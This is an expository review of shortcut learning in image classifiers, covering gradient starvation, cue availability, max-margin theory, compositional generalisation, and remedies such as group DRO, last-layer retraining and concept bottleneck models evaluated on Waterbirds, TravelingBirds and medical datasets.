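A network may stop learning shape once colour is enough to get the training images right. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient is the set of corrections that the loss prescribes for the weights. For an image with label $y$ and score $s$, the usual loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and the size of the correction is proportional to

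$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{ys}}$$

The correction is 0.5 at a score of zero. Once colour alone has pushed $ys$ to 5, it is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The model has to learn shape from the same corrections, so its progress on shape almost stops.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess, although every page contains the information it would need.

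They define starvation by what happens at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one cue stronger makes the network respond less to the other. In the example of circles and squares, the smallest weights would be $(1, 1)/2$ if colour had a strength of 1. Raising that strength to 4 cuts the weight on shape from 1/2 to 1/17. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. Its "features" are mathematical directions in the network, which need not match properties such as colour.

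To test the explanation, they added a penalty on large scores, which keeps a network from becoming so confident in one cue that the corrections vanish. They used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the best possible accuracy was 75%.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
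| Ordinary | 23.7% |
| With the penalty on large scores | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.0% |

The penalised network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both coloured-image networks scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. This is good evidence that starvation had kept the ordinary network from making full use of shape. It is weaker evidence that the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose its strength using the test images.

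### How predictive a cue is, and how available

In the worked example, a cue's strength combines how reliably it indicates the label with how easily a network can extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability and vary them separately. When both cues are imperfect, even a statistically optimal classifier may make some use of the less reliable one, so Hermann and colleagues compare each network with that classifier and count only the excess reliance as shortcut bias.

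In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger object. When the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if the smaller object's colour was more reliable. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, are such common shortcuts.

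The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images showing land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background and turning the background greyscale each improved accuracy on these images.

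Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two properties trade off in a very wide two-layer network with a common nonlinearity, the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose cue $i$ has availability $a_i$ and is right with probability

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

Here erf is a standard function that makes $\rho_i$ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as $\mu_i$ increases from zero. By the paper's measure, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available as the other. This result predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size, and the derivation relies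 on several approximations.

They also prove that linear networks are unbiased towards available cues, but "unbiased" here means only that the paper's sensitivity measure is equal for both cues. A linear classifier can still rely on shortcuts, because the rule they derive for a linear network gives each cue a weight proportional to $a_i\mu_i$. For products of 1 and 4, the weights are exactly $(1, 4)/17$, as in the worked example.

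Availability is also hard to measure independently of predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from what a network learns early, and finds that a shortcut's score rises with its correlation to the label. On Waterbirds, the measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another, so a developer could not rely on it to find every potential shortcut.

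### Why a few counterexamples often fail to help

One blue circle was enough to correct the linear classifier, but real networks often need far more examples. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, or 1,387 images. Average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 40.4%.

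Nagarajan and colleagues explain why such failures occur in tasks where shape alone predicts the label perfectly. One reason is that a network can memorise exceptions through other features. Suppose the blue circle in the training set also has incidental details, such as a scratch and an unusual shadow, that together add a third coordinate of 8. This value is plausible because an image has many pixels, and 64 small details of size 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

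| Training images | Smallest weights with margin 1 | Score of a new blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red circles and blue squares | $(1, 4)/17$ | −15/17 |
| The same, plus a plain blue circle | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| The same, plus a blue circle with incidental details | $(1, 2, 2)/9$ | −7/9 |

In the last row, the training image of the blue circle is $(1, -4, 8)$ and scores $(1 - 8 + 16)/9 = 1$, so the classifier gets it right. A new blue circle lacks that image's details and scores −7/9, so the classifier gets it wrong. The pure shape rule would classify both correctly, but its weights have length 1, compared with 1/3 for the rule that memorises the exception.

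Nagarajan and colleagues show that this can happen because separating a few images takes smaller weights than separating many. Let $r$ be the length of the smallest weights that classify only the exceptions without using colour, divided by the length needed to classify all the images without colour. If colour is coded as −1 or 1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{colour}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

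If the training set contains very few exceptions, $r$ might be 0.01, and the weight on colour is then at least 0.8. Changing an object's colour therefore shifts its score by at least 1.6, enough to turn a score of 1 into −0.6. As the exceptions become as hard to separate as the whole training set, $r$ approaches 1 and the weight on colour approaches zero. The number of exceptions therefore matters, and so does their variety, since near-identical ones are easy to memorise.

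The other reason is that training is slow to unlearn a cue. Return to the two-coordinate example, and let $p$ be the share of training images whose colour matches the label. Write $c = 4w_2$ for the amount that a matching colour adds to the score. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, the corrections to the colour weight cancel when

$$p\,e^{-(w_1 + c)} = (1 - p)\,e^{-(w_1 - c)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

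For $p = 0.99$, $c$ settles at about 2.3. Colour then becomes unimportant only if the weight on shape keeps growing, and this weight grows only with the logarithm of training time because the corrections shrink as the fit improves. Shape takes about 100 million times as long to reach ten times the influence of colour as it takes to reach twice the influence. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that the relative influence of colour falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after training time $t$ and is larger when the correlation is stronger. The classifier may get every training image right and still misclassify a blue circle with a blurred outline or an unusually intense colour.

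To isolate this second effect, they made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin classifier, because it adds no new points to separate. Even so, networks trained on the unequal set, including a ResNet, relied more on the cue.

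Networks usually learn from small random batches of images, which may reduce their reliance on shortcuts but does not reliably prevent it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that small batches favour the correct features, while training on the whole set at once favours shortcuts. However, Shah and colleagues trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method with random batches, and the networks still relied entirely on the simplest cue.

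Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim to have found every cause. They deliberately excluded harder cases, such as objects whose shape is sometimes unreadable. They also stress that classifiers can fail in several ways even on the simplest tasks.

### When a missing combination follows from known ones

Whether the information for a missing combination is available at all is a separate question from which cue training prefers. The answer depends on the network's internal code $z$. If the code is linearly factored, it is one vector for the shape plus one for the colour:

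$$z(\text{shape}, \text{colour}) = u_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour}}$$

The code for a blue square then follows from three other combinations:

$$z(\text{square}, \text{blue}) = z(\text{square}, \text{red}) + z(\text{circle}, \text{blue}) - z(\text{circle}, \text{red})$$

To check this, replace each code on the right with its sum. The vectors for circle and red cancel, which leaves $u_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}}$. For example, let $u_{\text{circle}} = (1, 0)$, $u_{\text{square}} = (0, 1)$, $v_{\text{red}} = (2, 1)$ and $v_{\text{blue}} = (1, 3)$:

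| Combination | Code | Shape score: $2z_1 + z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Blue circle | (2, 3) | 7 |
| Red square | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Blue square (missing from training) | (1, 4) | 6 |

The formula gives $(2, 2) + (2, 3) - (3, 1) = (1, 4)$, which is correct. The shape score works because changing red to blue changes the code by $(-1, 2)$, which leaves $2z_1 + z_2$ unchanged. Labelling every code with a score above 6.5 "circle" therefore classifies all four combinations correctly. If changing the colour moved the code in exactly the same direction as changing the shape, no linear classifier could detect one without being affected by the other.

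### Two combinations per value

The theorem by Uselis and colleagues extends this argument to two attributes with $n$ values each: two training combinations per value are enough to construct a linear classifier that is right about all the others. With three colours and three shapes, the training combinations could be:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | missing |
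| Blue | missing | seen | seen |
| Green | seen | missing | seen |

The code for a red triangle is the code for a blue triangle, plus that for a red square, minus that for a blue square. Similar sums give the other two missing codes. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to infer the remaining 80. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The code is exactly a sum for every combination, including those missing from training. Unlabelled properties, such as position, also contribute their own vectors to the sum.
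- The $2n$ vectors for the attribute values together span $2n - 1$ dimensions. Ten colours and ten shapes therefore need a code with at least 19 numbers.
- Every training combination has the same number of images, and the unlabelled properties vary evenly within each one, so that their effects average out.
- The training combinations form a single ring, as in the table, where one can visit all six by changing one attribute at a time and return to the start.
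- Every value of both attributes appears in training.

The ring matters because it connects all the values, which having two combinations per value does not guarantee. Suppose circles and squares are always red or blue, while triangles and stars are always green or yellow. Every value can still appear in two combinations, but nothing connects the two groups. We could add any vector to the codes for circle and square and subtract it from those for red and blue without changing the code of any training image. This would change the code for a red triangle, so the training images cannot determine that code.

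The proof also describes its $2n$ equations as independent, but one is redundant. In the table, the codes for red circle, blue square and green triangle have the same sum as the other three training codes. The result still holds, because the redundancy only allows one to add the same vector to every shape vector and subtract it from every colour vector, which leaves the sum of any shape and colour unchanged.

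Exact sums are a much stronger assumption, since networks trained from scratch came close to a factored code only after seeing most of the combinations. Also, if each known code is off by up to $\varepsilon$, a code inferred from three of them can be off by $3\varepsilon$, and longer chains can increase the error further.

The theorem also does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the right classifier. In CLEVR-CoGenT, the test with cubes and cylinders in different colours, spheres appeared in all eight colours. With a factored code, one could infer a blue cylinder from a red cylinder, a blue sphere and a red sphere. The best model still did much worse on the new colours of cubes and cylinders, so either its code was not factored or its later layers had learned a shortcut. The circles and squares at the start of this section show that a classifier can learn a shortcut even from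 a perfectly factored code. Their two coordinates are such a code, but the max-margin classifier still relied on colour when the training set contained only two of the four combinations.

### Values outside the trained range

If no training image is green, $v_{\text{green}}$ appears in none of the equations. The code for a green circle is $u_{\text{circle}} + v_{\text{green}}$, where $v_{\text{green}}$ could be any vector. Adding more red and blue objects, in any number of shapes, would not constrain it.

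Even a classifier that only has to report the shape may fail on an unseen colour. Suppose $v_{\text{green}}$ is $(3, 3)$ in the numerical example. A green square then has the code $(3, 4)$ and a shape score of 10, well above the threshold of 6.5, so the classifier classifies it as a circle. The classifier learned to ignore the difference between red and blue, but it may not ignore how green differs from both. Training on more colours can help because the classifier then has to ignore more directions, and these may account for most of the difference between green and the known colours.

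An ordered attribute such as size seems more promising, because one could continue the pattern. But many patterns agree on the training values. If objects of size 1, 2 and 3 have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the rule could be $g(s) = s$, which gives 6 for an object of size 6. It could also be

$$g(s) = s + (s - 1)(s - 2)(s - 3)$$

which fits the same three sizes and gives 66. Preferring the first rule requires an assumption about how the code changes with size, and a factored code does not supply one. It specifies only how size combines with other attributes.

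### What this means for concepts

A concept encoder learns from images like any other network, so it can learn the same shortcuts. If all the circles in the training set are red and all the squares are blue, the concept label "round" is identical to the original label $y$, so a linear encoder learns the weights $(1, 4)/17$ and classifies a blue circle as not round. The label predictor then receives the wrong concept and predicts "square", even if it has correctly learned that round objects are circles.

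One red square labelled "not round" would move the weights to $(1, 0)$, because it imposes the same condition as a blue circle labelled "round". A real network would need such images to be varied enough that its encoder could not memorise them. Small parts may need particular care, because the experiments on availability suggest that a network trained to report the bill could rely instead on a larger part of the bird that tends to occur with it.

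To handle a new combination of familiar values, the encoder also needs a code, such as a factored one, that keeps each concept readable when the others change. The encoder can still assign the wrong concept value to a bill longer than any in training, because neither a factored code nor a correct label predictor determines how it will respond to such a bill. A model can also reach the correct final labels through concepts with unintended meanings, a problem known as reasoning shortcuts, so accurate labels do not prove that the encoder is right. Concepts can therefore improve generalisation only where the concept encoder generalises.

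## Trials of remedies when backgrounds or hospitals change

A network that learns concepts may cope with new backgrounds better than an ordinary network, but developers have other options, some of which need less labelling. A concept model has to do at least as well as these simpler remedies do in trials.

### Group DRO on Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images that place birds on land or water backgrounds. The network classifies each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network could misclassify all 56 and still classify about 98.8% of the training set correctly.

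Researchers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into four groups, by bird and background, and give the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all images, it uses the average loss of the worst group:

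$$\hat{R}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Suppose a network has a loss of 2 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on every other group. Its average loss is only about 0.12 because the waterbirds-on-land group is so small. Its worst-group loss is 2, so training has to improve that group first.

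In practice, the procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, multiplies the corrections from that group by it, and raises the weight when the group's loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is high:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_{k} q_k\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_k}}$$

If two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2, one update with a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 changes their weights to 0.28 and 0.72.

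This was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 exceptions, by memorising incidental details, like the scratch on the blue circle in the earlier example. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, there is little left to improve in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the network from fitting every image, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early.

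| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary: training images | Ordinary: test images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When a network cannot fit every image, ordinary training lets accuracy fall on the smallest group, which lowers average accuracy only slightly, while group DRO keeps accuracy fairly high in all the groups. The effect was even clearer on the celebrity photographs, in which few men are blond. With the usual settings, both kinds of training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

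Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant they chose by trial. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 for a group of 3,500 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

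Showing the network each group equally often is much simpler than group DRO and was nearly as effective on Waterbirds. With every method tuned, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% for this approach, 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Both methods require someone to suspect in advance that the background is a problem and to label it in every training image. They also need some counterexamples, because no weighting can help a group with no images.

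More recent methods have improved only a little on these results. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, compared several on Waterbirds. SCER, a 2026 method that adds a penalty on the network's internal codes, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 92.3%. Group DRO reached 88.2%. "Just train twice", which gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong and so does not need background labels for the training images, reached 82.2%. The figure for group DRO is lower than in the 2019 study, but the two studies used different training procedures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

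### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network to avoid the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer. They took a network trained in the ordinary way and fitted a new last layer on a smaller set of images in which the background no longer predicted the label. This matched or outperformed the leading methods on standard tests of spurious correlation, with a small fraction of the computation.

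The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If new weights fix the errors, the earlier layers must already have represented the bird well, and the errors came mainly from how much weight the background received. The single blue circle that corrected the linear classifier in the theory section also changed only the weights.

This diagnosis may not apply to every network. The 2026 analysis of the XOR problem proves that a shortcut can suppress the correct feature while a two-layer network trains. If that happens, the last layer has nothing useful to reweight. The distinction between landbirds and waterbirds is also coarse, and a network pretrained on ImageNet probably represents much of it before it sees Waterbirds. Finer distinctions may be harder to recover. In Ahammed and colleagues' comparison on ordinary photographs of 200 bird species, last-layer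 retraining reached 83.7% accuracy and "just train twice" reached 89.0%.

The method needs fewer background labels than group DRO, but it still needs a set of images with unusual combinations. A hospital that has only ever used one make of scanner may find it hard to obtain such a set.

### Why new environments are harder

Waterbirds is a favourable test for these methods because every combination of bird and background in the test also occurs in training. A network used in a new hospital or forest lacks this advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this situation with DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets that includes Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. In each dataset, a network trains on images from several environments and is tested on images from another. For example, it might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings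 and be tested on sketches.

Many papers had proposed specialised training methods for this problem, but they used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the methods, including group DRO, under the same conditions. Ordinary training with carefully chosen settings did about as well as the best specialised method.

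This is compatible with the success of group DRO on Waterbirds. Giving more weight to waterbirds on land helps because the same group appears in the test, but doing the same for the hardest of three training hospitals may not help at a fourth, whose scanner and patients differ in some other way. Choosing settings is also harder, because the developers have no images from the new environment to compare them on.

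For concept models, the main lesson of DomainBed is that baselines need careful tuning. Improving on a hastily trained network is weak evidence for a concept model, which should also be compared with an ordinary network tuned with equal care.

### How a concept bottleneck works

The bird images in Waterbirds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the wing is black or the bill is hooked. These labels made CUB the standard dataset for concept models.

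Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for using such labels. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder $e$ turns an image $x$ into one score for each concept, and the label predictor $h$ turns these scores into a label:

$$\hat{y} = h(e(x))$$

The label predictor never receives the image. Almost any network can become a concept bottleneck model if one layer is resized to have one output per concept and each output is trained to predict its concept label. People have to supply concept labels for training, but the finished model needs only the image.

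Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In the independent scheme, the label predictor learns from the correct concept values $c_i$, and the encoder learns separately to predict each concept $j$:

$$\min_h \sum_i \mathcal{L}(y_i, h(c_i)) \qquad \min_e \sum_i \sum_j \mathcal{L}(c_{ij}, e_j(x_i))$$

The sequential scheme trains the encoder in the same way but then trains the label predictor on the encoder's outputs:

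$$\min_h \sum_i \mathcal{L}(y_i, h(e(x_i)))$$

If the encoder often misses a faint ring around the eye, a sequential label predictor can learn to give that concept less weight. An independent predictor gives it full weight because it was trained only on perfect concept values, but it is better suited to a user who corrects the concepts by hand.

The joint scheme trains both parts at once:

$$\min_{e,h} \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}(y_i, h(e(x_i))) + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}(c_{ij}, e_j(x_i))\Big]$$

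A larger $\lambda$ favours accurate concepts over accurate labels. At $\lambda = 0$, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. At intermediate values, training can adjust the concept scores to make the final label more accurate, but this also allows leakage, where the scores carry information about the label that is not part of the named concepts.

The crowdworkers' labels were noisy, because each came from one person who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", all of them got it. The team then kept only the 112 properties that applied to at least ten species.

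This makes the labels more consistent but ignores differences between males and females and between young and adult birds. It also labels parts that a photograph doesn't show. If a branch hides a bird's belly, the photograph still has a label for belly colour, so training rewards the encoder for inferring the colour from the rest of the image.

On ordinary CUB photographs, the concept models were somewhat less accurate than a standard network (see the table below). A multitask network had the lowest error, 16.2%. It learned to predict the concepts as an extra task but could use the whole image to predict the species. The concept models' loss of accuracy therefore came from forcing all the information through the bottleneck, not from the concept labels.

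Concept training also changed what the encoder learned. Linear classifiers trained to read the concepts from a standard network had an average error of 9.3%, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. A standard network may represent enough to separate landbirds from waterbirds, as last-layer retraining suggests, but still represent bill shapes and wing patterns poorly.

### TravelingBirds

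To test whether concepts protect against misleading backgrounds, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto photographs of other places. They assigned each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen kind of place, then shuffled the assignments for the test. The black-billed cuckoo, for example, appears on forest paths during training and in coffee shops during the test.

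| Model | Species error: ordinary CUB | Species error: TravelingBirds | Concept error: ordinary CUB | Concept error: TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate of the four models on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds are shuffled. It identified about 37% of the birds on shuffled backgrounds, compared with about 52% for the joint bottleneck. This difference is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the joint bottleneck only partly solved the problem, since it still misidentified almost half of the birds.

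The increase from CUB to TravelingBirds does not measure the effect of shuffling alone. The models in the CUB columns learned from unaltered photographs, and cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere may itself make it harder to recognise. Comparing models on TravelingBirds avoids this problem, because they all learned from the same pasted images.

Koh and colleagues explain the improvement by the fact that species share concepts. A smaller version with four invented species shows how this works:

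| Species | Place in training | Wing | Bill | Crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beach | Yellow | Short | No |
| B | Forest | Yellow | Long | No |
| C | Street | Black | Short | No |
| D | Kitchen | Black | Long | Yes |

A standard network can identify species A from the beach background alone. The beach is less useful to an encoder trained to predict wing colour, because half of the yellow-winged birds appear in the forest. If the encoder learns the actual wing colour and bill length, it can still recognise species A as a yellow-winged, short-billed bird when the background is a street.

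The crest gives no such protection. Only species D has one, so "crest" is true exactly when the background is a kitchen, and the encoder can use the kitchen as easily as the standard network can. In CUB, each concept must apply to at least ten species, which excludes this extreme case. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness depends on the chosen concepts and the kind of change, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

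Sharing concepts between species makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. Each kind of place belongs to one species in training, and every bird of that species has the same concept labels, so the background still determines every concept. In the example, "beach or forest" predicts a yellow wing perfectly. To use the shortcut with 200 species, the encoder would have to learn a list of at least ten kinds of place for each concept. If training favours simple rules, as the theory suggests, the encoder should usually learn to detect the wing rather than memorise the list.

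The concept errors suggest that the encoders still used the background to some extent. An error of 7.2% means about eight wrong concepts out of 112 per image, compared with about four on ordinary photographs. This is worse than it sounds because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent concepts at about one to nine, so an encoder that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

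Leakage probably does not explain the advantage over the standard network. The label predictor in the independent scheme learns only from correct concept values, so it cannot learn to exploit extra information in the encoder's scores, yet this scheme did as well as the joint one. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence. Its concept bottleneck reached an accuracy of 79.8% on CUB and 51.8% on TravelingBirds, almost exactly the joint model's results from 2020. Replacing the label predictor with small decision trees that received each concept only as present or absent reduced accuracy on TravelingBirds only to 47.9%, so most of that accuracy did not depend on fine differences in the concept scores.

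It is less clear whether the bottleneck is necessary. The TravelingBirds comparison leaves out the multitask network, which had the same concept labels and the lowest error on ordinary photographs. If that network also did well on shuffled backgrounds, the benefit would come from the labels rather than the bottleneck, and developers could get it without losing accuracy.

TravelingBirds may also make the concepts look more useful than they would be in nature. It assigns backgrounds at random, so species that share a concept appear against unrelated backgrounds, whereas real species with similar bodies often live in similar habitats. Many long-legged birds wade in shallow water, so an encoder could learn to predict long legs when it detects water. Shen and colleagues suggest that something like this happened when their model wrongly predicted "long legs" for a CUB photograph. Adding more wading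 species to the training set would not break this link, because their photographs would have the same background.

However, the experiment does show an advantage of concept labels over group DRO. Every species in TravelingBirds has only one kind of background in training, so group DRO has no counterexamples to emphasise. Concept labels can still help because species with different backgrounds share some of the same concepts.

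### Deleting background concepts by hand

CUB's labels took a great deal of work, and few datasets have anything similar. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead extracted concepts from CLIP and named them automatically. Each "concept" is a pattern that an algorithm finds first and names afterwards, so the name may not fit.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses CLIP's code $a$ for an image as a combination of many units, of which only a few are active at a time. Its training loss has two parts:

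$$\|\hat{a} - a\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_k u_k$$

The first part is small if the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is close to the original code. The second adds up the activity $u_k$ of all the units and so keeps most of them at zero. Each unit contributes a fixed direction to the reconstruction. Since CLIP represents words and images in the same space, the researchers could name each unit after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words had the code closest to that direction. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the units' activity.

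They tested this on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds without any counterexamples in training. They restricted the classifier to five units per class and looked at the names:

| Class | Names related to birds | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

Half of the ten units had little to do with birds, and "forest" and "beach" directly described the background. Rao and colleagues then removed either the five other units or the five bird units and measured accuracy again:

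| Units in use | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 98.6% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird units only | 96.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Other units only | 95.0% | 85.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Removing the five other units raised worst-group accuracy by almost 14 percentage points and lowered accuracy on each of the familiar combinations by less than two points. The only manual work was reading ten words. The classifier without bird units was still right about most birds on their usual backgrounds, so testing it only on those combinations would hardly have revealed a problem.

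Nobody could have told from the data which units to remove, because those and the useful ones both predicted the training labels well. The person who deleted "beach" supplied that information. Removing units by hand works only if the shortcut has a recognisable name and the person knows it is irrelevant. A name such as "clic" does not indicate what the unit detects.

Even with only bird units, the classifier got 28.7% of waterbirds on land wrong. One possible reason is that two units, "gull" and "ducks", are too few to cover all waterbirds. Another is that the units may respond to backgrounds. Rao and colleagues note that spurious correlations learned by CLIP would probably persist in the concepts, citing a "plane" unit that was active for a picture of an airport terminal. If the "gull" unit partly detects sea and sky, deleting "beach" removes only part of the shortcut.

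Comparing 71.3% with 91.4% does not show how this method ranks against group DRO, because group DRO was trained on data that included counterexamples and used a different network. The units were also quite coarse. The researchers did not find detailed concepts such as birds' body parts, which they attribute to the autoencoder's training images. It is therefore unclear whether the approach would work for species that differ only in such details.

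### Medical concepts across hospitals

Some ordinary X-ray classifiers have relied on which hospital an image came from or on markers in the image. A concept model would instead base its diagnosis on findings such as fluid around the lung. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tested this approach, using concept bottlenecks for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

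Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks (KnoBo) starts with medical documents, such as textbooks and articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A language model searches these documents and proposes concepts that a doctor might check. The researchers then train a recogniser for each concept on images with written descriptions, from which the language model determines whether the concept is present. A simple label predictor combines the concept scores into a diagnosis.

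The evaluation of KnoBo covered 20 datasets. In the confounded ones, the diagnosis was correlated during training with something irrelevant, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, and this correlation changed in the test data. KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned networks on these datasets by 32.4% on average. PubMed was the most useful source of concepts.

In TravelingBirds, the encoder learned its concepts from the same images that linked background to species, and the concepts helped only because several species shared each one. KnoBo's recognisers can instead learn what fluid around the lung looks like from a separate collection of images, where the misleading link need not exist. Only the label predictor learns from the confounded images, and its input is a list of clinical findings that does not include the hospital.

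The recognisers can still learn shortcuts. If most patients with fluid around the lung in the separate collection were lying down for the X-ray, a recogniser could respond to the patient's position. It would then give too many positive results for fluid at a hospital that X-rays most patients lying down, even though the concept list is medically sensible.

Part of the improvement may also come from the additional images and reports, which a network trained only on the confounded data lacks. The confounding in these datasets is also deliberately severe. In the earlier pneumonia experiments, networks trained on data from hospitals with equal disease rates lost little performance at a new site. The average improvement of 32.4% is therefore not an estimate of what a hospital would gain by switching to a concept model.

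### How much labelling each remedy needs

The remedies use different kinds of human knowledge, which makes a fair comparison difficult:

| Remedy | What people have to supply | Does it need images with unusual combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The background of every training image | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | The background of a smaller set of images | Yes, in that set |
| Concept bottleneck on TravelingBirds | 112 properties for each of 200 species | No |
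| Discover-then-Name | A decision about each of ten named units | No |
| Medical bottleneck | Medical documents, and images with written descriptions | No |

The work needed to label CUB depends on whether the labels describe each photograph or each species. The original crowdworkers gave 312 answers for each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million in total. After the majority vote, however, the concept models used only one list of properties per species, a table of 22,400 entries that an expert might fill in largely from a field guide. Medical concepts can't be labelled once per diagnosis in the same way, because two patients with the same diagnosis can have different findings.

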